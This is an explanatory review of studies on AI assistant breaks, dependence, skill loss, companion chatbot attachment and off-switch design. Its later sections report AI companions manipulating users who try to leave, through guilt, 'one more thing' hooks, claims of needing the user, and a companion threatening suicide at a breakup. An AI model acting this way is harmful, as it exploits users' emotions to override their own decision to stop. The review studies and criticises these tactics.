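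## Two weeks without AI assistants: the 2026 ChatGPT experiment

People use AI assistants for work emails, code, recipes and medical questions, so giving one up means losing different things than leaving a social media feed does. Zhao and colleagues tested a two-week break from AI assistants on 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026 and posted the results that November. During the break, people became slightly less lonely and spent time with more people. Two weeks after they got AI back, they reported using it much less than the control group did, but their ChatGPT records showed no clear difference.

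No other randomized experiment published by early December 2026 seems to have taken AI assistants away from established users for days at a time and then measured how much they went back to using them. Other studies provide partial evidence, including a diary study of Korean workers and several experiments on how well people perform once AI help stops.

### Studying established users

Many earlier experiments gave people a chatbot and observed the effects. This method can only show what happens to new users, who are also getting harder to find. In *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, lead author Dora Zhao told Dolan (2026) that assistants were already common when researchers were planning the new study, and that a deactivation experiment seemed well suited to studying sustained use.

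The team wanted to study everyday tasks rather than companionship. About 84 percent of participants said productivity was their most frequent use of ChatGPT, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2 percent of the topics in their past chats. Using AI for everyday tasks could still affect people's social lives, either by freeing up time for friends or by replacing the colleagues and relatives they would otherwise have asked for help.

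The two-week group had to stay off AI assistants for 14 days and the control group for one day. Everyone answered a survey at the start, four more during the two weeks and one more two weeks after they ended. They also filled in 11 short daily surveys about their mood, work and company.

### Less loneliness, more company

| Outcome during the two weeks | Difference from the control group (SD) | Statistically significant |
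|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Social interactions per day, from the daily surveys | +0.15 | Yes |
| Time spent socializing, from the daily surveys | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working, from the daily surveys | −0.05 | No |

The differences in daily company grew during the break. The gap in time spent socializing widened by about 0.024 SD a day, or roughly 0.3 SD over two weeks, so a break of a few days might have shown very little difference.

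Emotional state and broader wellbeing did not change significantly. The 2018 Facebook experiment found nearly the opposite, with better mood and hardly any change in loneliness. But the AI study was too small to detect a mood change as small as the 0.060 SD from the 2020 Facebook experiment, so the contrast is weaker than it looks.

The loneliness result is uncertain. A rough calculation from the published p-value gives a 95 percent interval from a fall of about 0.01 SD to a fall of about 0.19 SD. As Dolan points out, the researchers had planned the sample to detect effects of at least 0.30 SD. With this margin of error, an estimate has to reach about 0.09 SD to be statistically significant, so if the true effect were 0.05 SD, any significant result would overstate it.

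Zhao and colleagues also departed from their preregistered analysis, which compared loneliness at the start and end of the break. Their main result adds all the surveys in between. When they ran the planned type of comparison and adjusted it for dropout, they got estimates of similar size and direction.

Working time stayed about the same, but the experiment did not measure how much work participants finished or how well they did it. Someone who works the usual eight hours without ChatGPT may finish less or do worse work.

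### Why a break from a work tool might reduce loneliness

Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI had been displacing small exchanges with other people. At the end of the break, they asked the two-week group to describe in their own words how their social interactions had changed, then used software to sort the answers. About 42 percent of the answers described an improvement, another 42 percent described little or no change, and 9 percent described a worse or mixed experience.

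Only 7.7 percent of the answers mentioned turning to people for something the participant would otherwise have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. More people (19 percent) described seeking out company or staying longer in conversations, and 9 percent said they had more free time or fewer distractions. People may not think to mention a question they asked a colleague, so 7.7 percent could be too low. But on these figures, replacing AI's help with human help is probably only part of the explanation.

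The researchers also tested whether the people who socialized more after one week were less lonely at the end. In separate analyses, extra socializing accounted for a fall in loneliness of about 0.025 SD, and greater satisfaction with social interactions accounted for about 0.054 SD. These results fit the researchers' explanation but don't prove it, because participants were randomly assigned to give up AI, not to socialize more. Someone who already feels less lonely may be readier to accept an invitation.

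Experiments that add conversations offer some evidence that human contact matters. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial in which students texted a chatbot, texted an unfamiliar first-year student or wrote a one-sentence daily journal. The chatbot reduced negative mood compared with the journal, but only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026) describes a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, in which conversations with a chatbot may even have left people lonelier. Both experiments tested chatbots as conversation partners, whereas most of the people in Zhao and colleagues' study wanted help with a task.

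People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer had a larger drop in loneliness. Daily time spent on AI made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, so removing it changes more. But early adopters may differ from later ones in age, job or temperament. Daily time was also self-reported, and people estimate it poorly, which could hide a real relationship. They are more likely to remember roughly when they opened an account.

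### After access returned

| Measure two weeks after the break | Difference from the control group | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Reported time on AI | 0.43 SD less | Yes |
| Reported intensity of use | 0.28 SD less | Yes |
| Reported problematic use | 0.12 SD less | No |
| Time, messages and sessions in ChatGPT's records | Slightly less on all three | No |

Members of the two-week group who shared their records spent 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT in the two weeks after the break than in the two weeks before it, or about five fewer minutes a day. This change did not differ significantly from the control group's.

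The simplest explanation for the gap between the surveys and the records is that the break changed how people thought about their use more than it changed the use itself, as in the 2018 Facebook experiment.

But the records are also very imprecise. For time on ChatGPT, the p-value was 0.80, which means that the estimated difference was only about a quarter of its standard error. The two-week group could have been using ChatGPT a good deal less than the controls, or a good deal more. So the records don't confirm the reported reduction, but they don't refute it either, and they can't rule out a rebound. (The published figures for the number of sessions are no help, because the p-value corrected for multiple tests is lower than the uncorrected one, which is impossible with the researchers' method.)

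Reduced use of other AI products is a less convincing explanation. Everyone in the study had named ChatGPT as their main assistant, so their use of other products had limited room to fall.

People who shared their records may also differ from those who didn't. About 74 percent of each group's follow-up respondents shared them, so the break doesn't seem to have made people more or less willing to share. Comparing reported use among only the 326 people who shared their records would help test this explanation. If their reports showed the same large reduction, differences between sharers and non-sharers could not explain the gap.

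At the follow-up, the two-week group also reported feeling more competent and more autonomous than the controls, by 0.18 SD each. Neither difference had been significant when the break ended. Perhaps people needed time with AI available again to notice that they could manage without it, or could choose when to use it. That would be a change in their relationship with the product even if the time they spent using it stayed the same, but the evidence for this is only two survey scales in a sample that had shrunk by nearly a third.

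The two-week group was also still less lonely, by 0.16 SD. This is larger than the 0.10 SD difference during the break, but the interval is wide (roughly 0.03 to 0.30), so there is no good evidence that the benefit grew. If people really had gone back to their old level of AI use, something else must have kept loneliness down. They might have kept seeing the friends they had got back in touch with. This is a guess, because the follow-up survey covered wellbeing and AI use but not in-person contact.

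Participants only had to accept $40 a week. They did not name the smallest sum they would take before and after the break, which would have been a useful measure of attachment. The study therefore can't show whether they would accept less for a second break, as the people who left Facebook in 2018 would.

### Dropout, hidden use and the people who said no

Uneven dropout is the most serious weakness. The gap remained at the follow-up, when 76 percent of the two-week group responded, compared with 66 percent of the control group.

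The completion rate at the end of the break was 86 percent in the two-week group and 74 percent among controls. To equalize the rates, an analyst would have to remove about 13.5 percent of the two-week group's finishers. If loneliness follows a bell curve and the analyst removes the least lonely finishers, a rough calculation puts the rise in the group's average loneliness at about 0.25 SD, more than twice the estimated effect. Adjusting for initial loneliness would reduce that figure, but the benefit might still disappear.

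This is a worst case, and real dropout is rarely so selective. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for dropout using what they knew about the people who left. This works if people with the same recorded characteristics and earlier answers were equally lonely whether they left or stayed, which would not be true if, for example, some control participants stopped answering because of a bad week that no survey had captured.

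Noncompliance is less of a worry for the loneliness result, because AI use during a break would usually make the break look less effective than it was. Some participants may have hidden their use of a rival assistant on their phones, since admitting it could cost them the $80 bonus. A tool that blocks whole websites also cannot easily remove the AI answers on a search page. If the 19 percent of finishers in the two-week group with a known violation got no benefit, the effect on the group's other finishers would be about 0.12 SD instead of 0.10.

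Participants' expectations could have the opposite effect, since the controls knew that one day off was not much of a detox. But someone who believes a break does people good would probably expect to feel happier as well as less lonely, and reported mood did not improve.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, provided a grant that helped pay participants. Zhao and colleagues say they chose to study ChatGPT before they received the money, and that OpenAI had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

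The study included only people willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. It almost certainly missed those who can't imagine a week without AI, which limits what it can show about attachment. The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and found 2,895 who would accept, though some of the rest were excluded for other reasons, such as not using Chrome.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid experienced software developers $50 an hour to work on their own projects and randomly chose which tasks they had to do without AI. More developers than in its earlier study declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those it surveyed had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. One said that working the old way was "like trying to get across the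 city walking" after getting used to Uber.

METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Even so, some professionals would not go without AI for half their tasks at $50 an hour, while the ChatGPT participants gave it up completely for $40 a week. Results from the ChatGPT participants may not generalize well to those professionals.

### Four working days in South Korea

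In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 11 students and workers in South Korea to stop using language models for four working days. They chose people who used the models often and scored high enough on a dependency questionnaire. One didn't follow the rules, which left ten people aged 22 to 36, including a junior developer, a DJ and an English teacher. Participants wrote in a diary whenever they wanted to use a model, and gave an interview at the end.

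Participants most obviously missed the speed. Several had not realized how much time AI had been saving them, and one rearranged her schedule or worked overtime to keep up. They found it tedious to work out search terms for Google. Some lowered their standards, like the graduate student who stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Lowering standards in this way shows how working hours could stay level in the American experiment while the quality of the work slipped.

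Asking people for help felt awkward. One student feared looking like a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions they could easily look up. But some who did ask found people more helpful than the model, and another student thought colleagues would talk more if the break lasted a year. The American experiment fits that prediction, since the difference in company grew over the two weeks.

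Participants also regained a sense that the finished work was theirs, and they understood their own reasoning better when they had to build it themselves. With less time, they had to decide which tasks mattered to their profession. One computer science graduate student decided that learning to code unaided wasn't worth the effort. A break can make people more deliberate about using AI without making them want to use it less.

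The study has no control group, and Oh and colleagues did not track how much participants used AI afterwards. The number of diary entries does not measure how strong participants' urges were, because the ten participants wrote 200 entries in four days, the minimum of five a day each that the researchers had asked for.

Two participants' remarks bear on what happens after a break. The computer science student had been putting tasks off until the study was over, and that kind of backlog can cause a brief rebound. An undergraduate said she wouldn't have joined if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Even a study that recruits dependent users can therefore miss the periods when they need the tool most.

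### Performance once the help stops

That undergraduate's problem may be a source of attachment that hardly arises with Instagram. If people get worse at a task while AI does it for them, they have a practical reason to go back to using AI, whether or not they crave it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. One group solved practice problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the other worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People could skip a problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

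| Experiment | Solved without help: AI group and controls | Skipped: AI group and controls |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people analysed) | 57 and 74 percent | 20 and 11 percent |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand (585) | 71 and 77 percent | 10 and 7 percent (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76 and 89 percent | 8 and 1 percent |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying GPT-5's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 people from the control group but only 6 from the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened participants with a test taken before anyone had AI, and the difference shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

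The controls had also just practised on their own, so the AI group may have missed a chance to improve rather than lost any ability. In the second experiment, the 61 percent of the AI group who mostly asked for answers did worst, while those who asked for hints did about as well as the controls. But people chose how to use the AI, so the two kinds of user may have differed in other ways. The whole session lasted about 15 minutes, and participants took the test immediately after losing access to the AI, so the effect might be gone by the next day.

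Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder and asking the AI again becomes more tempting. This would be a kind of habit formation, but they did not test the final step by giving the AI back and seeing whether the AI group used it more.

Other randomized experiments found no such harm. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates who could use AI while learning about an unfamiliar topic scored 0.27 SD higher on a test taken without it, and the advantage persisted a week later. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve with or without an AI assistant, then asked follow-up questions that everyone answered without one. Some of the gains from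 using AI carried over to those questions, and the researchers found no evidence that it had made anyone perform worse.

The tasks may explain the disagreement. In Cruces and colleagues' study, the follow-up questions were about the problem participants had just worked on, so good advice from the assistant could still help. A new fraction problem requires doing the steps again. The undergraduates had to learn a topic and could use AI as a tutor, and those who asked it to explain concepts improved their later essays more. Liu and colleagues cite a similar pattern in a 2025 high school experiment by Bastani and colleagues. Practising maths with GPT-4 worsened students' later unaided results, but a version designed to guide them did less harm.

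Comparisons without random assignment look more alarming but are harder to interpret. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle study in which people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. The people who asked for help may have been slower to begin with. PPC Land reports on a working paper that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils, in which AI raised homework scores by 18 percent and lowered closed-book exam scores by 20 percent.

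In the best-known case, from medicine, experienced doctors became less likely to find precancerous growths (adenomas) when working without AI after their hospitals introduced it for colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 22.4 percent of the procedures they did without AI, down from 28.4 percent before its introduction. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections: the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly.

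No one has yet tested regular users' unaided skills before and after two weeks without AI, which would connect this research to breaks. The higher sense of competence in Zhao and colleagues' follow-up suggests that some confidence may return, but it doesn't show that people can solve more problems.

### Chatbots that people could simply stop using

A different way to measure attachment is to pay people to use a chatbot, then stop paying them and see who keeps using it. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular AI companion, or playing word games such as Wordle.

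Four weeks later, 65 people from each group answered a survey. In the chatbot group, 14 (22 percent) said they had kept using Replika after the study, and 6 (9 percent) were still using it. In the word-game group, 40 (62 percent) said they had kept playing, and 26 (40 percent) were still playing. Some of those who continued did so for only a few days.

Most people did not become hooked on the product after three weeks of daily chat, even though it was designed for companionship. But Wordle is a demanding comparison, because it offers a new puzzle every day and many people play it anyway. The participants also hadn't sought out a companion, and people who do may become attached much more easily. All these figures come from memory.

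In 2024, researchers asked some members of another group of volunteers to talk to an AI about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while the rest used AI as they normally would. The first group grew more attached to the AI but did not report becoming more dependent. A year later, Suh, Hadley and Saha surveyed 114 of the 149 volunteers for *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) and found no significant difference between the groups in dependence or problematic use, though with so few people they could have missed a moderate one.

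People's reasons for using AI predicted problems better than the experimental group they had been assigned to. Those who had wanted escape or company from AI in 2024 reported more difficulty controlling their use in 2025. Suh and colleagues found that using AI to manage feelings or difficulties accounted for more of this link than frequency of use did. However, they measured these uses at the same time as the problems, so the problems could have come first.

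The chatbot's design may also matter. Kirk and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports trials in which 3,534 people used AI models adjusted to seek a relationship with the user to varying degrees. Over four weeks, participants kept showing signs of wanting to continue, but their enjoyment began to fall short of that desire. Attachment was greatest with models that sought a relationship moderately, rather than those that sought one most strongly.

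## AI companions that resist goodbyes, and AI products that are withdrawn

The people who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks had agreed to stop and knew when they could start again. Leaving can be harder for users of AI companions, which are chatbots designed or used mainly for friendship, romance or roleplay. Some companions respond to a goodbye with a plea to stay, and companies have changed or withdrawn companions that people wanted to keep. Researchers have tested the pleas in randomized experiments. The evidence on withdrawn products and on quitting comes mostly from interviews and Reddit posts, which describe what some people went through but can't establish how common those experiences are or what caused them.

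### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three collections of real conversations, the share that included a farewell ranged from 11.5 to 23.2 percent. The share was higher for longer conversations and passed 50 percent among the longest. An app can therefore often detect when one of its most engaged users is about to leave.

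The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then send a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Their abstract calls these "real farewells", although the users were simulated. Two of the researchers read 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six types.

They judged 59 percent of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, 57 percent of Talkie's, 31 percent of Replika's, 26.5 percent of Character.AI's and 13.5 percent of Chai's. The average for these five apps is 37.4 percent. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

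The average gives each app equal weight, so it doesn't show how often a typical user gets such a reply. Some of the classifications are also debatable. "You're leaving already?" counts as manipulation, though friends often say it to each other. On apps where users create the characters, some of the clinginess may come from the user who wrote the character. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether companies wrote these tactics into their products or the models learned them in training.

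### Testing whether the replies work

In the main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. The researchers then told them to say goodbye and randomly assigned them to receive either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies modelled on the apps' own. Participants could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange of this kind from an invented app and rated how inclined they would be to stop using it. The table shows the results of both experiments and the app test.

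| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Time stayed (seconds) | Messages sent | Wish to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something to come | 16 percent | 98 | 3.6 | 43 (not significant) |
| Physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm | 13 percent | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 20 percent | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
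| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 34 percent | 43 | 1.0 | 48 (not significant) |
| Claim that the companion needs the user | 21 percent | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The experiments did not include a sixth type, in which the app carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. This type made up 3 percent of the apps' manipulative replies. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some replies fitted more than one type.

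All five replies kept people chatting longer than the friendly farewell did. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative replies led to up to 14 times as many messages as the friendly farewell, although their published averages suggest closer to 16. The multiple is large because people sent almost no messages after the friendly farewell. The difference in chat time was 82 seconds.

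The design probably exaggerates how much the replies kept people talking against their wishes. The researchers told participants when to say goodbye, so participants had not decided to leave. The manipulative replies also invited an answer, while the friendly farewell did not, so someone who typed a polite second goodbye counted as staying longer. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 75 percent of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43 percent they were polite about it. Including a harmless question for comparison, such as whether the user wanted a reminder tomorrow, would have shown how much of the effect comes from any invitation to reply.

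### Curiosity, anger and guilt

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and pleased they had felt on reading the reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed for "one more thing". Anger explained some of the extra messages after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time. This is consistent with people sending a quick retort and leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. Because the experiment randomized only the replies, not participants' feelings, these explanations are less certain than the effect itself.

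In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after 5 minutes of chat as after 15. People who received it were more curious than those who got an ordinary farewell, but they did not expect to enjoy continuing the chat any more than that group did. The experiment replicated the main finding in a new sample, though with the same research team and a similar chatbot.

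Guilt might matter more in a long relationship than it did after 15 minutes with a new chatbot. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. One woman said her companion kept asking whether she was only there to meet some need of her own, so she repeatedly swore that she loved it. She came to feel it might need company more than she did. An experiment with a new chatbot can't reproduce a sense of duty that has built up over a year or more.

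### What the tactics cost the company

Replies in which the companion claimed to need the user or to be holding them back made people much more inclined to quit the app. The "one more thing" reply kept people longest and did not increase their wish to quit. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at noticing such manipulation. Yet in the experiment with the invented app, readers rated the reply as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, so they noticed something, though not enough to put them off. A later summary by De Freitas (2026), also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation when they see a manipulative intent.

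A company that judges replies by time spent and by complaints would therefore have little commercial reason to stop using the hook. But these ratings record only what people said they would do after reading a single exchange with an invented product. The experiments show that a reply can delay an exit by a minute or so, but none measured whether people came back the next day, so the effect on later attachment is untested.

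Nobody seems to have repeated the original test on the same six apps to see whether they have changed. The closest is a check that Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues made in November 2025 and reported in *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026). They told five companion apps that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Replika, the only app in both studies, asked what was making the user want to cancel. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go!" HiWaifu's reply was slightly guilt-inducing but ended with the character walking away. Rauh and colleagues note that these were single messages and not a systematic test. They also found it unclear how to unsubscribe from four of the five apps.

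Pleas to stay can also appear in the interface, rather than in the chatbot's messages. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Character.AI's account-deletion screen warned users in 2025 that they would lose "the love that we shared". One user found this manipulative, especially towards children who were having second thoughts about deleting.

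### Leaving a companion after months together

Interviews suggest that a companion's resistance to a goodbye can make people hesitate or can drive them away. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees used a Character.AI companion that another user had modelled on a mentally ill character from a book. When she wanted to break up, it threatened suicide. She ended the relationship anyway and said she was now scared to try another. A second woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but its farewell made her wonder whether she should. A third interviewee left the app Kindroid and went back because its animated characters seemed so lifelike, so a product can draw people back even without resisting their departure.

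In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 44 percent of participants chose to say goodbye to the AI when given the option, and they reported more distress at parting than those who did not. The odds of choosing a goodbye were twice as high after a month of chats as after a single session, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one month or one session. People who felt more distress also expressed a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. This correlation could mean that parting from one companion leads people to seek another, or that the same people are prone to both distress at parting and seeking AI companionship.

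### When the company ends or changes the companion

Three well-known withdrawals took different forms. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay, a feature many users valued, but kept the companions themselves. It restored the feature for existing users the next month. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. After complaints, it restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit over the following weeks.

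*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) is the broadest study of such losses. The researchers used a language model to find 86,551 Reddit posts that might concern the end or disruption of a relationship with an AI, and analysed about 800 of them closely. In a trial run, the model picked out 68 posts where the researchers found only 50, so 86,551 is not a count of people in grief. The posts end in early January 2026, before the final retirement of GPT-4o.

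After the 2023 change, Replika users called their companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". Some users described Character.AI's ban on minors as "absolute hell". In these posts, people who had named their companion and treated it as a partner tended to write about heartbreak, while those who treated it as software complained about poor service. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues that found depression and traumatic responses after the Replika update. These accounts are good evidence that the grief can be real and intense, but they can't be used to estimate what share of users felt it, because people who weren't very upset had less reason to post.

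Many users thought of the companion as separate from the company's product. They saved chat logs, wrote summaries of its personality and tried to recreate it elsewhere. One user said a companion that had started on GPT was now "running in Kindroid", and another had partly "reincarnated" one on Google's Gemini. If many users move their companions this way, a company's records would show a lasting drop in use even though those users were still as attached to their companions and spent as much time with them on a rival product.

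People who believed they could undo the loss often kept trying. One user repeatedly loaded old conversations into a new chat to bring a companion back, failed, and described being addicted to the cycle. Such hope was sometimes reasonable, since both Replika and OpenAI partly reversed their changes. But a company that withdraws a product, restores it and then withdraws it again may teach people to keep checking whether it has returned.

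Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that people who chose the ending themselves showed greater closure. Their summary of common responses only weakly supports this, because it lists repeated attempts to fix things after user-chosen endings too. Their paper opens with a married father who uninstalled a roleplay app because it was taking over his thoughts, then felt empty and broken even though he had chosen to leave.

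### What people try when they want to quit

Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments, written up to April 2025, by people who described themselves as addicted to chatbots. No clinician had diagnosed them, and the researchers acknowledge that critics doubt whether chatbot addiction is a real condition. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 45 described relapse or failed attempts to cut down and 38 described withdrawal; two people had dreamed of relapsing.

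The researchers distinguish people absorbed in fictional worlds they had built with the chatbot (125 entries), people attached to it as a friend or partner (86) and people who couldn't stop asking it questions (13). These groups overlap, especially the first two. Only 79 entries included an assessment of how well a way of quitting had worked.

| What people tried | Entries | How it went |
|---|---|---|
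| Stopping or cutting down, often by deleting the app or account | 28 | 13 found it helpful and 15 did not |
| Similar activities without a chatbot, such as writing stories or roleplaying with people | 12 | Nearly all helpful for people absorbed in fiction |
| Hobbies | 8 | Nearly all helpful for people absorbed in fiction |
| Spending time with other people | 7 | Helpful for all 4 attached to a companion, and for none of the 3 absorbed in fiction |

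Several people deleted the app but then downloaded it again. One had repeatedly deleted a ChatGPT account without managing to stop using it. After deleting an app, people still want a story or company, and they can reinstall it within minutes. Substitutes may work better because they satisfy the same desire in another way. One user suggested choosing hobbies that match the characters, so someone who roleplayed with chefs might take up cooking.

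The striking contrast in the last row rests on only seven entries. People also judged their own success at the time they posted, so someone who took up drawing last week may call it helpful and be back on the app next month. People who deleted an app and never thought about it again are unlikely to post in a forum on chatbot addiction, which could make deletion look less effective than it is.

Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, used language models to sort posts from two Reddit forums, one on chatbot addiction and one on the dangers of AI. They found 153 posts mainly about relapse, recovery and support, and 72 mainly about ways of coping. The first group includes successes and encouragement as well as setbacks, so its size is weak evidence of how often people relapse. One person in the study had depended on a chatbot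 for about a year when it gave a reply so upsetting that it may have been a turning point. As with the suicide threat, a bad experience with the product may have weakened the attachment.

### Why the way of leaving matters

Someone who chooses a break can prepare for it and go back to the product afterwards. When a company withdraws a companion for good, the user can't go back, and may move to another product, look for human company or do without. Finding out which would take records from every AI product the person uses.

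Withdrawing a product also affects all its users, including those missing from paid experiments because no sum would persuade them to stop using it. So the mild average effects of the ChatGPT break don't show that losing a companion is harmless, nor does the grief on Reddit show that a voluntary break from a work assistant is dangerous.

A gradual reduction gives people time to find substitutes while they still have some access. Character.AI's step-down gave users that time, but the company imposed it, and it ended in a permanent ban. No study seems to have compared the step-down with a sudden cut-off. The German phone experiment compared cutting down with stopping and found no clear difference in later use, but its participants had volunteered and kept their phones.

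Cutting down slowly also exposes people more often to the product's replies to their goodbyes. A user whose companion disappears overnight never says goodbye to it, and one who deletes the app may do so only once. Someone who cuts down from two hours a day to one has to end a conversation every evening, and on some apps has to turn down "one more thing" each time.

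## What the experiments imply for an off-switch on AI assistants

An off-switch is a control that lets a user stop, limit or leave an AI product, temporarily or permanently. Nearly all the evidence on how to design one comes from studies of social media and phones. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks, measured the effects of a break but didn't test any control that people could use in ordinary life. The researchers write that giving up AI completely is unlikely to be practical or desirable, given its benefits, and they would rather see assistants that help people connect and work together. An off-switch fits that view because it lets people keep the assistant and decide when to use it and what to use it for.

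### How far the evidence from social media carries over

The argument for limits on social media is based on evidence that people have trouble controlling their use. Participants in the paid phone study used six apps 16 percent less when they could set their own limits, and most would give up money to keep the tool. No published study seems to have offered a similar tool to regular users of an AI assistant, so it is unclear how much of their use they would rather have avoided. Allcott and colleagues distinguish addictive features, which people would choose in advance not to have, from engaging ones, which people would happily let themselves have more of. Drafting a report with ChatGPT probably counts as engaging for most people, but a conversation that lasts until two in the morning may not.

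People also stay on social media because their friends are there. A student who leaves Instagram while friends stay on it misses plans and jokes. Stopping use of an AI assistant doesn't cut anyone off from friends, so a solitary break from AI should be easier to keep up. But work can create pressure to keep using it, because a person who stops looks slow if colleagues finish drafts in half the time with AI. Chatbots may also change what people expect of each other, as when a Korean student feared that asking a colleague a simple question would look lazy. Allcott and colleagues note that newer social media platforms rely more on content selected by algorithms than on friends, which makes them a better guide to chatbots than the Facebook of 2018.

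A bigger difference is that people use assistants for paid work. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance, information and writing made up 77 percent of use, while relationships or personal reflection came up in only 1.9 percent of messages. People in the phone study gave up an hour of social media for $2.50, but an hour with an assistant can save someone a day's work. A limit measured only in minutes could therefore cut off the most valuable use and leave a pointless half-hour untouched. But people can also use a useful tool out of habit. Many check their work email for no reason, and someone who asks a chatbot to settle every small question may be doing it just as automatically.

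A person who closes ChatGPT can still encounter AI assistants in search engines, email and office software, whereas leaving Facebook means closing one account. The earlier experiments give reason to worry about this, since people who quit Instagram in 2020 spent almost all the time they gained on other apps. However, people often read the output of embedded AI in passing, and few feel a strong urge for another search summary. Blocking every assistant would suit someone who wants to practise writing unaided, but would annoy someone who wants to stop late-night chats without helping them.

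A chatbot can also answer a user who tries to leave. In experiments with a companion chatbot, people stayed about 80 seconds longer when it hinted that it had more to say. An assistant that has just fixed a spreadsheet may have less hold on its user, and the end of a task is a natural stopping point that an endless feed lacks. A chatbot can encourage users to leave, too. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude has been telling users to go to sleep, which some found thoughtful and others annoying. It often got the time wrong, and one user described being told to go to bed at 8:30 in the morning. A clock and a rule set by the user would work better than the assistant's guess.

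### Setting a limit and getting past it

Users should choose their limits in advance, because people in the phone study cut their use with limits that took effect only the next day. The product should also offer to help set them. Most participants set a meaningful limit after a guided survey, although few had expressed much interest beforehand. Allcott and colleagues say that people rarely use existing tools partly because companies bury them in settings menus. It makes sense for an assistant to offer limits by time of day and by function as well as by minutes, since some minutes of use are worth much more than others.

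When a limit takes effect, the user should be able to override it after a short wait, since even a six-second wait cut teenagers' social media use by about a third. The best length is unknown because Allcott and colleagues have not yet published their comparison of delays, and nobody seems to have tested any delay on an AI assistant. Until someone does, users could choose the wait when they set the limit, with a default of a minute or two.

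An override should last for one session. Changes to the limit should take effect the next day, as they did in the phone study, so that people can't avoid the wait by deleting the limit.

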